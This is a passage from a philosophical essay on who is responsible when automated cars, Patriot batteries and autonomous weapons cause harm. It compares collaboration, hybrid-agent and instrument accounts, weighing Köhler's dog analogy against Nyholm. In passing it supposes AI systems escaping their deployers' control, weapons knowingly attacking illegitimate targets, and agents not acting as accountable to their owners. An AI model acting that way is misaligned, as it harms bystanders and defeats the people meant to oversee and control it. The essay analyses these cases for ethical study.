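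Miller adds a restriction that particularly affects weapons. He denies that robots can take part in morally significant joint actions, or even joint doings, because they can't recognise moral properties. One of his examples is a sentry robot, made by Samsung for the border between North and South Korea, that can identify people and fire on them by itself once it has been programmed and activated. Its programmers could program it not to fire at anyone who is unarmed and out of uniform, but this is only a rough substitute for the moral rule and can fail, for example when a spy dresses as a civilian.

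The sentry's inability to recognise innocence is a good reason not to trust it with a machine gun, but a poor reason to deny that it and its operator are doing something jointly. Miller says that his definition of joint action contains no moral concepts, and regards this as an advantage. A child soldier who doesn't grasp what is wrong with killing civilians can still help the others shell a village. So if a robot can have a joint doing with someone when they move a piano, it could presumably have one when they guard a border. Its inability to recognise innocence would matter when we decide who is responsible for the deaths.

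### Four ways of working with a machine

Schmidt and Loidolt classify interactions between people and machines by whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether humans have fully anticipated what the machine might do. They distinguish three types of interaction this way, and add a fourth that depends on what kind of beings the participants are.

- In **coordination**, each side pursues its own goal and takes account of the other. For example, a virus scanner might pause when the user needs the computer's memory.
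- In **collaboration**, they share a goal that the human has set, and humans have anticipated and programmed the whole range of things the machine can do.
- In **cooperation**, they also share a goal that the human has set, but humans have not fully anticipated what the machine can do, for example because it learns from data.
- In **social partnership**, both sides are conscious beings who can treat each other as more than a means.

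Schmidt and Loidolt count collaboration and cooperation as joint action in a basic sense. The machine must detect what the human is doing, interpret it as a contribution to the shared goal, and take it into account. They grant that machines can do this because it seems to require only information processing. They point out that engineers who model joint action usually follow Bratman, whose theory is about the content of people's intentions and is therefore fairly easy to turn into software.

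Their reason for withholding full partnership comes partly from Kant. We use our partners for many purposes, but we must also be able to treat them as ends in themselves, which we can't do with a hammer. Whether something can be an end in itself depends on what it is, so a driver can't turn her car into a partner by feeling close to it. They don't require partners to be fully rational, since people can partner with children and working animals. But they doubt that a machine without consciousness could qualify.

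Schmidt and Loidolt also think that full partners must experience each other as conscious. You can see a friend's anger in his flushed face and tense posture. A robot might infer that he is thirsty from the air temperature and his facial movements, but without any understanding of what thirst is like. The engineers' models leave this out, along with the commitments and feelings that other theories of joint action emphasise. Schmidt and Loidolt don't rule out machines becoming partners one day, but they think the necessary technology is not in sight.

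Their basic joint action is harder for a car to achieve than it first appears. McGee's Tesla registered that he was pressing the accelerator and warned him that it would not brake. That is no evidence that it interpreted his speeding as an attempt to get home sooner. A dishwasher also responds when someone opens its door, without having to interpret why. A car would come closer to collaborating if it recognised that the driver was changing lanes to take an exit and changed its route accordingly.

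The classification doesn't depend on supervision. An unsupervised robotaxi could collaborate with its passenger if it took enough account of what the passenger was doing. Someone could also supervise a machine whose goals they don't share. In Schmidt and Loidolt's main example of cooperation, which is imaginary, the supervisors decide not to intervene. A solar-powered rover exploring an unknown planet takes a winding route through the shade, which puzzles the scientists on Earth. When they try to steer it into the sunlight, it warns them that the sunny route is not optimal, and they let it carry on. Months later, they discover energy fields that would have drained the rover on that route.

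The rover contributed something that nobody had anticipated, and the scientists contributed by working out what its behaviour meant. This seems more like working together than anything that happens in an automated car. But the scientists' power to take control of the rover did not help bring about the discovery, and they would have prevented it if they had insisted on using that power. The example also depends on the machine being right, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 deferred to a system that had misidentified a Tornado jet.

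This classification raises a further problem for basing collaboration on supervision. A machine moves from collaboration to cooperation when its behaviour becomes less predictable, and unpredictable machines are harder to supervise. Schmidt and Loidolt also insist that machines remain tools in both kinds of interaction. Köhler could accept almost all of this and object only to the word "joint".

### One agent made of a human and a machine

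Another view is that the human and the machine together form a single agent, often called a hybrid agent. A group such as a company can arguably act even though no one member does everything it does, so perhaps a driver and a car can too. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, attribute a view of this kind to Christian Neuhäuser, who thinks the machine would carry some of the responsibility for what the hybrid does.

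Hakli and Mäkelä reject this. They argue that even a robot with all the abilities of a moral agent would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because it is a product of engineering. A person whose values were all implanted by a brainwasher might lack autonomy for a similar reason. And if a robot can't be a moral agent, they argue, it can't be partially responsible either. But the robot could still be part of a hybrid agent without bearing any responsibility itself, so the idea of a hybrid agent needs separate consideration.

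*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* defends the idea. According to *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), a human and an AI system can form a collective agent without sharing consciousness if they meet three conditions:

- **Goal alignment:** the machine's objectives fit the human's goals and values.
- **Functional complementarity:** each has abilities that the other lacks, so that they do better together than either would alone.
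- **Stable interactivity:** they keep adjusting to each other reliably over time.

A radiologist and a system that detects tumours might qualify as acting together. The radiologist learns when the system tends to be wrong and corrects it, and the system improves in response. The radiologist also keeps control of the overall goals, so the arrangement includes a kind of supervision.

A driver who supervises a car might meet the first two conditions. The car doesn't become impatient, and the driver may understand an unusual situation that the car can't interpret. The third condition is harder to meet because it requires the driver to be actively engaged. Someone who has stopped watching is not adjusting to the car, and neither is someone who watches but wrongly expects it to brake, like many of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment. On this account, a driver helps form a collective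 agent by supervising well, not merely by being able to intervene.

The usual objection to such views is that they include too much, a problem philosophers call "cognitive bloat". If anything that contributes to thinking is part of the thinker, then a scholar who constantly uses Google and Wikipedia while writing a paper has a mind that extends to their servers. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that a component belongs to the agent only if it is inseparable from the way the whole system processes information and is indispensable to it, and that anything else is a tool.

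This standard excludes Wikipedia, but it may exclude the car as well. A Level 2 driver can switch off the automation and drive home, so the automation is neither inseparable from her nor indispensable. If we relax the standard enough to include the car, we may have to include a lot of other equipment. A Patriot crew can't see distant aircraft without radar, and they use it constantly, yet nobody would say that the radar dish is defending the airbase alongside them.

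Even a successful defence of hybrid agents might not help Nyholm, because someone can be part of an agent without acting with its other parts. An airline's accountant and pilots all belong to the company that flies people to Lisbon, but the accountant isn't flying the plane with the pilots. Similarly, even if a passenger and a car made up one agent that drove to the shop, the passenger might not have been driving.

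The difference is clearest when a person and a device are closely integrated. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and could hardly find her way without it. They call the driver and the app an extended agent, written A[E], in contrast to a collective agent, A+E. The app extends what the driver can do, but she is not collaborating with it, because it is not autonomous. Nyholm later suggested that AI systems might extend our own agency in this way.

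An automated car is a better candidate for the E in A+E because it is more like a delivery robot, which Telakivi and colleagues do treat as autonomous. But being autonomous only makes the car a possible collaborator. This is a problem for the hybrid view. If the human and the machine are very closely integrated, they look like one person with a device. If they are loosely connected, they are two agents, and we still have to find out whether they are acting together or one is using the other.

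Larger groups raise the question of responsibility again. The University of Oxford's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* imagines a future Boeing in which AI systems work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors. Some mixed groups like this will act badly, but they may not be responsible in the way groups of people are, because they may lack the moral understanding that responsibility seems to require. Treating a car and its driver as a group would create the same problem, although the driver could still be blamed as an individual.

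### Co-agency and care

Some writers use "co-agency" for a much looser relation. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) describe a composite case of a boy, Noah, who washes his hands compulsively. He is offered a wristband that alerts him when it detects signs of stress, so he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge takes over. His family learn from the alerts which situations upset him, and his therapists can adjust their goals. Kropp and Renner think agency emerges from these interactions and doesn't belong to the boy or the wristband alone.

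This is a good way to understand how the treatment works. For example, if the family started avoiding every situation that set off the wristband, they might make his anxiety worse, and nobody would discover this by studying the device alone. But like accounts of distributed agency in warfare, this one is too broad for working out who is acting together, since the network also includes cost pressures and data protection rules.

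Kropp and Renner give supervision an important role. The wristband can't detect its own technical faults, so people have to notice them and override it when necessary. People also decided to use it. These are reasons to hold people responsible, but they would apply equally to an overseer who took no part in the treatment.

It can still be useful to compare arrangements without deciding whether anyone is acting together. *Behind the Paper* summarises a framework for AI systems that take some initiative. The framework covers how much initiative a system has, which decisions it may make, how people oversee it and who is responsible. Switching a Patriot battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode gives the battery more initiative, although the same crew are watching the same screens. The framework would distinguish the two modes, even though both could be called "supervised".

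*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) places the most weight on the supervisor's attention. Parks draws on the ethics of care, which puts noticing and responding to particular people's needs at the centre of morality. On this view, a human and a machine have genuine shared autonomy only if they combine the machine's computing power with human attentiveness, and if someone can answer to the people affected.

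Parks applies this standard to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software detected her six seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber had designed the car to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who was not paying enough attention. By Parks's standard, this was a failure of shared autonomy, even though the driver could have intervened.

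This standard describes how people and machines ought to work together, but it doesn't define when they are doing so. If a surgeon and an anaesthetist both neglect a patient, they are operating badly, but they are still operating together. Parks also says that a good AI system is a "care prosthesis", which helps people notice and respond to others. We value an artificial leg because it lets someone walk, but we wouldn't normally say that the person and the leg walk together.

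The table compares what these accounts require. "Supervision" here means being able to watch the machine and to stop it or take over.

| Account | Is a shared goal needed? | Is consciousness needed? | Is supervision enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasser and Wilby: minimal joint action | Yes, but the machine doesn't choose it | Not in the machine | No |
| Miller: joint action | Yes, a collective end | Each needs beliefs and intentions it could in principle be conscious of | No, each must do an interdependent part |
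| Miller: joint doings | One outcome must satisfy the human's end and the machine's function | Not in the machine | No, though watching might count as the human's part |
| Schmidt and Loidolt: collaboration and cooperation | Yes, set by the human | Not in the machine | No, the machine must take account of what the human is doing |
| Schmidt and Loidolt: social partnership | Not always | Yes, in both | No |
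| *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* | Yes | Not in the machine | No, they must also complement and keep adjusting to each other |
| Kropp and Renner: co-agency | No, some goals emerge along the way | Not in the machine | No, co-agency comes from the interactions in the network |
| Parks: shared autonomy | Not a separate condition | The human must be attentive | No, the supervisor must pay attention and someone must be answerable |

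## The view that the machine is an instrument

None of these accounts makes someone a machine's partner merely because they supervise it. But the humans in Nyholm's cases still seem responsible for what their machines do, and if collaboration doesn't explain why, something else must. Köhler thinks they are responsible because they use the machines as instruments. People already have rules about how carefully to use things, what sellers owe to buyers and what risks a user may impose on others, and he thinks these rules also settle who is responsible for the harm an automated car or weapon does. Miller also regards robots as instruments, but Köhler's view is harder to defend because he grants that the instrument is an agent.

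### Dogs, trainers and handlers

People have used agents as instruments for thousands of years. They ride horses, plough with cattle, keep cats to catch mice and train dogs to find drugs. These animals pursue goals, often under supervision, and nobody thinks they are morally responsible. When one of them injures someone, we have a fair idea how to find out which human, if any, was at fault. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, likewise notes that parents can be to blame for what happens to their children and dogs, even though the children and dogs may be agents themselves.

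Köhler distinguishes the duties of people who supply an animal from those of people who use it. Someone who trains and sells police dogs must:

- train each dog well enough for its job
- make sure that a handler can control it to a reasonable degree
- reduce the danger it poses and warn buyers about the danger that remains
- see that its handlers know how to work with it
- check that all these conditions hold.

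The designers of an automated car have corresponding duties. A trainer who sold a dog to unprepared handlers for work the dog couldn't do would face much the same complaints as Tesla did in the Miami trial.

A police officer who uses an attack dog must not set it on innocent people and must keep it from harming bystanders. The officer also has to know the risks, make sure the dog's training suits the task, and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. Köhler applies these duties to people who use AI, who shouldn't, for example, modify a system in ways that increase the risk. McGee did something similar when he held down the accelerator, which stopped his car's cruise control from braking.

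In a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one critic of the comparison points out that dogs have dispositions before any human intervenes. This difference is real, but it gives designers less of an excuse. A breeder has to start with dogs as they are, whereas a car company chooses the sensors, training data and tests. Köhler himself says that designers have stricter duties than trainers because they have more control.

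*Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, uses the dog comparison as practical advice. It notes that if a dog attacks someone, the human is accountable, while the dog is killed to protect the public. Sparrow could agree, since neither killing the dog nor scrapping a robot is a punishment. The guide also compares ways of limiting a weapon's freedom to a walled exercise area and to a lead that the handler can shorten. The wall works even when nobody is watching the dog, so a user can keep an instrument under control without supervising it.

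### A dog and a machine with the same risk

Responsibility gaps are supposed to arise because the machine's agency comes between the humans and the harm. To test this, Köhler imagines that you could do a job with either a dog or a machine that works partly by chance, each with a five percent chance of harming an innocent bystander. He thinks you would be equally responsible for using either, even though only the dog is an agent. If AI is an agent only in the way that a dog is, its agency shouldn't affect your responsibility either.

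We can extend the test by adding a security guard who also has a five percent chance of harming a bystander. If the guard beats somebody up, he is to blame, and you may be less to blame than if you had used the dog. So agency sometimes matters to responsibility, but the guard, unlike the dog, is a moral agent and can take the blame himself. Someone who thinks a weapon's decisions relieve its commander of responsibility seems to treat the weapon like the guard, even though the weapon can't take the blame.

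*The Start Button Problem* (2025) calls it "unquestionable" that the agency of AI causes the responsibility gap, but Köhler's test is a good reason to doubt this. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) instead attributes the gap to a lack of control, because neither the users of an AI agent nor its developers and deployers control it completely. But dog owners don't completely control their dogs either, and they can still be responsible for what their dogs do.

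A better objection is that the test assumes the risk is known. Trainers know roughly how often a certain kind of dog bites, but there may be no one who knows how often a new learning system will do something terrible. Agency could matter indirectly, by making the risk hard to estimate. This is a serious practical problem, but an untested drug poses it too without being an agent. Not knowing the risk is also a weak excuse, since someone who can't tell whether the chance of harm is five percent or fifty has a good reason not to take it.

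### Two kinds of unpredictability

Köhler thinks that people mean two things when they say that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do. One is that nobody can predict its behaviour. The best chess engines make moves that no human could have predicted, but this doesn't matter, because a chess move can't hurt anyone. It would matter if an officer sent out an armed robot without being able to predict whether or how it would carry out its task. Köhler calls this reckless and holds the officer responsible for the result, so the unpredictability is a reason to blame the officer.

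The chess engine also shows that you can predict a system's results without predicting each of its actions. You don't know which move it will play next, but you can be confident that it will beat you. Similarly, a passenger doesn't need to know when an automated car will change lanes, as long as she has good reason to think it won't hit anyone.

People may also mean that nobody can rule out harm, even from a system that its designers have tested until they are confident in it. Köhler replies that the same is true of a reliable attack dog. Users who know about the risk are often responsible if something goes wrong, depending on how large the risk was, how bad the harm was and whether the designers did their part. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, nobody is responsible, and Köhler says we should call the harm an accident, not a responsibility gap.

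Whether a risk is low can depend on who is taking it. Suppose each trip in an automated car has a one in ten million chance of killing somebody. A passenger can reasonably ignore that, but a company that runs 100 million trips a year should expect about ten deaths. Each death might be an accident from the passenger's point of view, but the company knew that such deaths would happen and decided to run the service anyway.

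### Are accidents gaps by another name?

Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a merely minimal agent does something that nobody is responsible for, but that a human would have been responsible for doing. A careful handler's well-trained dog unexpectedly biting a child would meet this definition. Himmelreich notices that the definition covers animals, and says that this raises the question of why gaps are a moral problem at all. Köhler's claim is best understood as a similar challenge, though it might seem merely to rename the gap. We regard the bite as a misfortune, so those who find the machine case more troubling need to explain why.

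Sparrow would say that autonomous weapons are more troubling because they would make such cases normal. However, if a weapon often killed people it shouldn't, its users could foresee this. If they kept using it, they would usually be reckless and therefore to blame.

The hard case is a weapon that regularly kills civilians by mistake, but fewer than human soldiers would kill. An officer who deploys it foresees some of these deaths and may still be doing the right thing. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, suggests that a commander who refused to use AI that could reduce civilian harm might also have dirty hands. Filler insists that the moral burden must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. That seems right, but Köhler's account has no obvious place for this burden. If the officer took every reasonable precaution, the account seems to classify the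 deaths as accidents, which is odd because the officer expected and accepted them.

Other philosophers reject the terms of this dispute. Peter Königs thinks that gaps exist but are harmless, a position that Champagne (2025) criticises. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent and distracts people from failures of control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea with two narrower ones, one about what people can know and one about misplaced control. Köhler could welcome this, because the duties he describes are largely about knowing the risks and keeping reasonable control. But the new terms would leave open what the officer owes to the civilians' families.

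### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich has an answer to that. He defends the responsibility of commanders by looking more closely at what they control. On his definition, a commander has control over whether something happens if there is an order such that:

1. if she gave the order, it would happen in all relevantly similar situations
2. if she didn't give the order, it wouldn't happen in any of them.

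If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a compound at noon, she controls whether the compound is hit. Suppose she instead orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, without staying in contact, and it mistakenly bombs surrendering soldiers. She didn't control whether it would bomb *those* soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led it to attack someone else or nobody. But she did control whether there would be a mission on which it might bomb people. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and argues that controlling it gives her the control that responsibility requires.

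He supports this with the example of a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies but is obviously responsible. The comparison isn't quite fair to the commander, because the killer ensures that somebody will die, whereas her mission could have ended without any wrongful deaths. She controls only whether to deploy the weapon and take the risk.

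In another of Himmelreich's examples, an injured climber will die without help, and the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save him. The attempt fails, and the climber and one of the rescuers die. Himmelreich thinks the head of the team may not be blameworthy but is still *answerable*, which means having to explain the decision and perhaps apologise for the harm. This better describes the officer whose weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. It also gives the relatives part of what Sparrow thinks they are entitled to, since the officer has to explain why she took the risk, though she may be unable to explain why the weapon targeted those people.

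Himmelreich extends the argument to a weapon that, like Sparrow's aircraft, deliberately attacks people it knows to be illegitimate targets, and holds that the commander takes that risk too. This is convincing if she had some reason to think it could happen, but tests of how often a weapon misidentifies people may be of little use in predicting how often it would knowingly attack illegitimate targets.

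Himmelreich and Köhler differ about what people are responsible for. According to Himmelreich, the commander is responsible for taking the risk, not for the bombing. Two commanders who sent identical weapons on identical missions would then seem to be responsible for the same thing, even if only one of the weapons killed anybody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue similarly that all users of automated cars should share the cost of crashes. Köhler says that someone who imposes a severe risk is responsible for the harm if it occurs, which is closer to how people normally talk.

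Himmelreich's argument doesn't help us choose between Köhler and Nyholm. He compares the weapon to a soldier, but the commander controls the risk in the same way whether she is working with the weapon or just using it.

### Where the two accounts disagree

In Driver, the traveller is the car's user, so Köhler holds the traveller responsible for using it carefully. In Company, he holds the engineers responsible because they designed the car. His explanation is simpler than Nyholm's, which has to count software updates as supervision. It also covers the first crash caused by a fault, before any update.

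Köhler explains the bank robbery by saying the adult is using the child. He admits the case is messier than the others. The child has goals of its own, so the adult has less control over it than a driver has over an automated car. The child's interests also matter morally, whereas current AI probably has no interests. He thinks the adult is still responsible for the same reason the driver is.

But the adult's responsibility doesn't seem to depend on using the child. Suppose the robbery was the child's idea, the adult went along with it for fun, and the child kept all the money. It would be odd to say that the adult was using the child for the adult's own ends, but the adult would still be responsible for helping to rob a bank and for letting a child carry a gun. Neither philosopher's explanation is needed here, and criminal law doesn't have to choose between them. The law has long had ways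 of dealing with people who get others to commit their crimes, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes Neha Jain's survey of existing legal doctrines that could apply to people who deploy autonomous weapons.

The table shows who is responsible on each account in six cases.

| Case | If they are collaborating | If the machine or child is an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The traveller, as supervisor | The traveller, as user |
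| Company | The engineers, as supervisors | The engineers, as designers |
| The bank robbery | The adult, who leads it | The adult, who uses the child |
| A freak crash although everyone was careful | One or more of the humans | Nobody, because it was an accident |
| A robot escapes the control of the people who deployed it | Possibly nobody, which would be a gap | Anyone who took too great a risk in building or deploying it |
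| A robot appears from nowhere and starts fighting | Possibly nobody, which would be a gap | Nobody, because nobody is using it |

Nyholm and Köhler disagree most clearly about the freak crash. Nyholm says there should be no real doubt that the humans in such collaborations bear significant responsibility, and he doesn't make an exception for careful ones. He could say, as Himmelreich does, that they are answerable without being blameworthy, but then Köhler might agree with him. For the escaped robot, Köhler's approach gives the more plausible result. If a dog slips its lead and bites someone, we ask whether the owner had a good grip and a sound lead, and we don't conclude that the owner's responsibility ended when the dog got away.

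The same people are usually to blame on both accounts, but it still matters which is right, partly because Nyholm's requires much more. It needs a theory on which cars can act together with people, and the most demanding theories rule that out. Köhler's account works whether or not machines can share intentions.

Köhler's account also handles cases with several humans better than Nyholm's. De Jong objected to Nyholm that a car's owner and the company that updates it aren't obviously collaborating with each other. A dog's breeder and its buyer may never meet again after the sale, but each has duties, which either or both can fail in. Köhler's account doesn't settle how much each is to blame if both fail, but we can use it to consider their blame without first treating them as one group.

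The choice may also affect how the public thinks about these machines. Evans, Robbins and Bryson, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), worry about calling commercial products "co-workers" and want a sharp distinction between real and fake peers. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more we humanise AI systems, the more easily their makers can dodge responsibility. Nyholm holds the humans responsible, so this complaint would be unfair to him, but a company could still misuse his vocabulary by describing a defective car as a partner that let people down.

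*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants still saw developers as causally responsible even when they gave the AI a leading role in causing the harm. Adding a developer to the story lowered their ratings of the human user but hardly changed those of the AI. They also judged a developer who ignored safety evaluations for profit much like one who never carried them out, which fits Köhler's idea that designers have a duty to check. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) found that participants treated AI agents as tools or material that belonged to somebody, not as collaborators. Both studies are about what people think, so they can't show that Köhler is right, but they suggest that his view is close to common sense.

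### Using a partner

Köhler's argument that people use these machines doesn't by itself rule out that they also act together with them. A general who uses soldiers to take a hill may also be fighting alongside them, and a restaurant owner who uses a chef to attract customers may also be cooking with the chef. The objection applies even to Köhler's favourite example, a handler and a dog, which police forces often describe as a team. The dog finds the scent, the handler chooses where to search, and each responds to what the other does.

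According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher John Sullins sees a guide dog as part of a network that includes its breeder, trainer and user, and considers the dog itself morally praiseworthy. But one can admire a guide dog without giving it moral credit, just as one can admire a toddler's kindness without thinking she is a moral agent.

Köhler needs to claim only that a handler's responsibility comes from using the dog, so he can accept that the two can also be partners. If the handler hurries past a row of lockers and the dog misses a bomb in one of them, we would blame the handler for rushing the search, whether or not we thought of the two as a team. Since the dog can be both an instrument and a partner, Köhler's objection to Nyholm depends on his separate argument that the passenger and the car needn't share an intention.

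Jörg Noller rejects the choice between instruments and partners for a different reason. In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) argues that AI is too interwoven with human life to be just a tool, because people supply the data it learns from and build it into what they do. On this view, AI extends human agency. Noller (2025) similarly describes language models as neither quasi-subjects nor mere instruments. But something can still be a tool even if people helped to make it and it has changed how they live. Writing is an example, since a forger who writes a false will is using a pen as a tool.

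### Instruments that outperform their users

The comparison with dogs is harder to apply to machines that are better than their users at the task. Dogs are also better than people at smelling drugs, but a handler can open the suitcase and check whether the dog was right. The crew of a Patriot battery often can't check in time whether the system has identified an aircraft correctly.

A guide dog is a better comparison, because a blind person relies on it for something he can't check himself. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command that would lead their owner into traffic. If a well-treated guide dog walks its owner into a cyclist, the owner may have had no way of knowing something was wrong, so we would want to know how its trainers prepared it. When the user can't judge the instrument's work, more responsibility moves to the people who supplied it.

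This suggests that Köhler is wrong about one detail, his claim that users of AI should follow even stricter norms than users of animals because they have more control and can better assess the risks. That may be true of someone using a simple robot with a reliable off switch, but it isn't true of the Patriot crew, or of a small business that relies on an AI agent whose work nobody there could do or check.

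AI agents can seem to use people, rather than the other way round. *Human Tool* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent plans the work, keeps track of it and asks people for information it needs, such as their preferences. People who worked this way did better, apparently because the agent took over the work they were less suited to. *Human Tool* denies that this reduces people to objects, since the work still serves their purposes. That is reasonable, because a patient who answers a surgeon's questions isn't the surgeon's instrument. But the patient isn't responsible for the surgeon's mistakes either, and if an AI agent runs the operation, its makers and the hospital will have to answer for much of what the surgeon would have.

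*Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that people tend to treat an AI agent's owner as responsible, although the agents don't reliably behave as if they are accountable to their owner. It asks whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user whose request set off the behaviour, the organisation that deployed the agent, or the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer. On Köhler's account, several of them may have failed in different duties. Similarly, if a guard dog obeys any stranger, its trainer has done a bad job, its seller should have noticed, and its owner shouldn't leave it at an open gate.

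This gets harder as more people contribute. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) says that people normally hold a machine's operator responsible, or its manufacturer if the machine doesn't meet its specification, but warns that with autonomous AI agents responsibility could become so diffuse that it loses its force. An open-ended agent may have no specification precise enough to tell whether the agent met it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that an agent's behaviour can result from a combination of a developer's instructions, a user's request, the agent's own output and other agents. Nobody has centuries of experience with such instruments, so little is settled yet about what Köhler's duties of reasonable control and sufficient training require for them. He acknowledges that philosophers and computer scientists still have to work out the details.

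They must also make sure that the rules don't reward carelessness. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended mainly on fault, designers and operators of AI agents might use the agents' autonomy as an excuse, and operators might escape liability by not controlling them. In moral terms, Köhler can reject that excuse, because someone who chooses to let a dangerous dog run loose can't plead that it was out of control.
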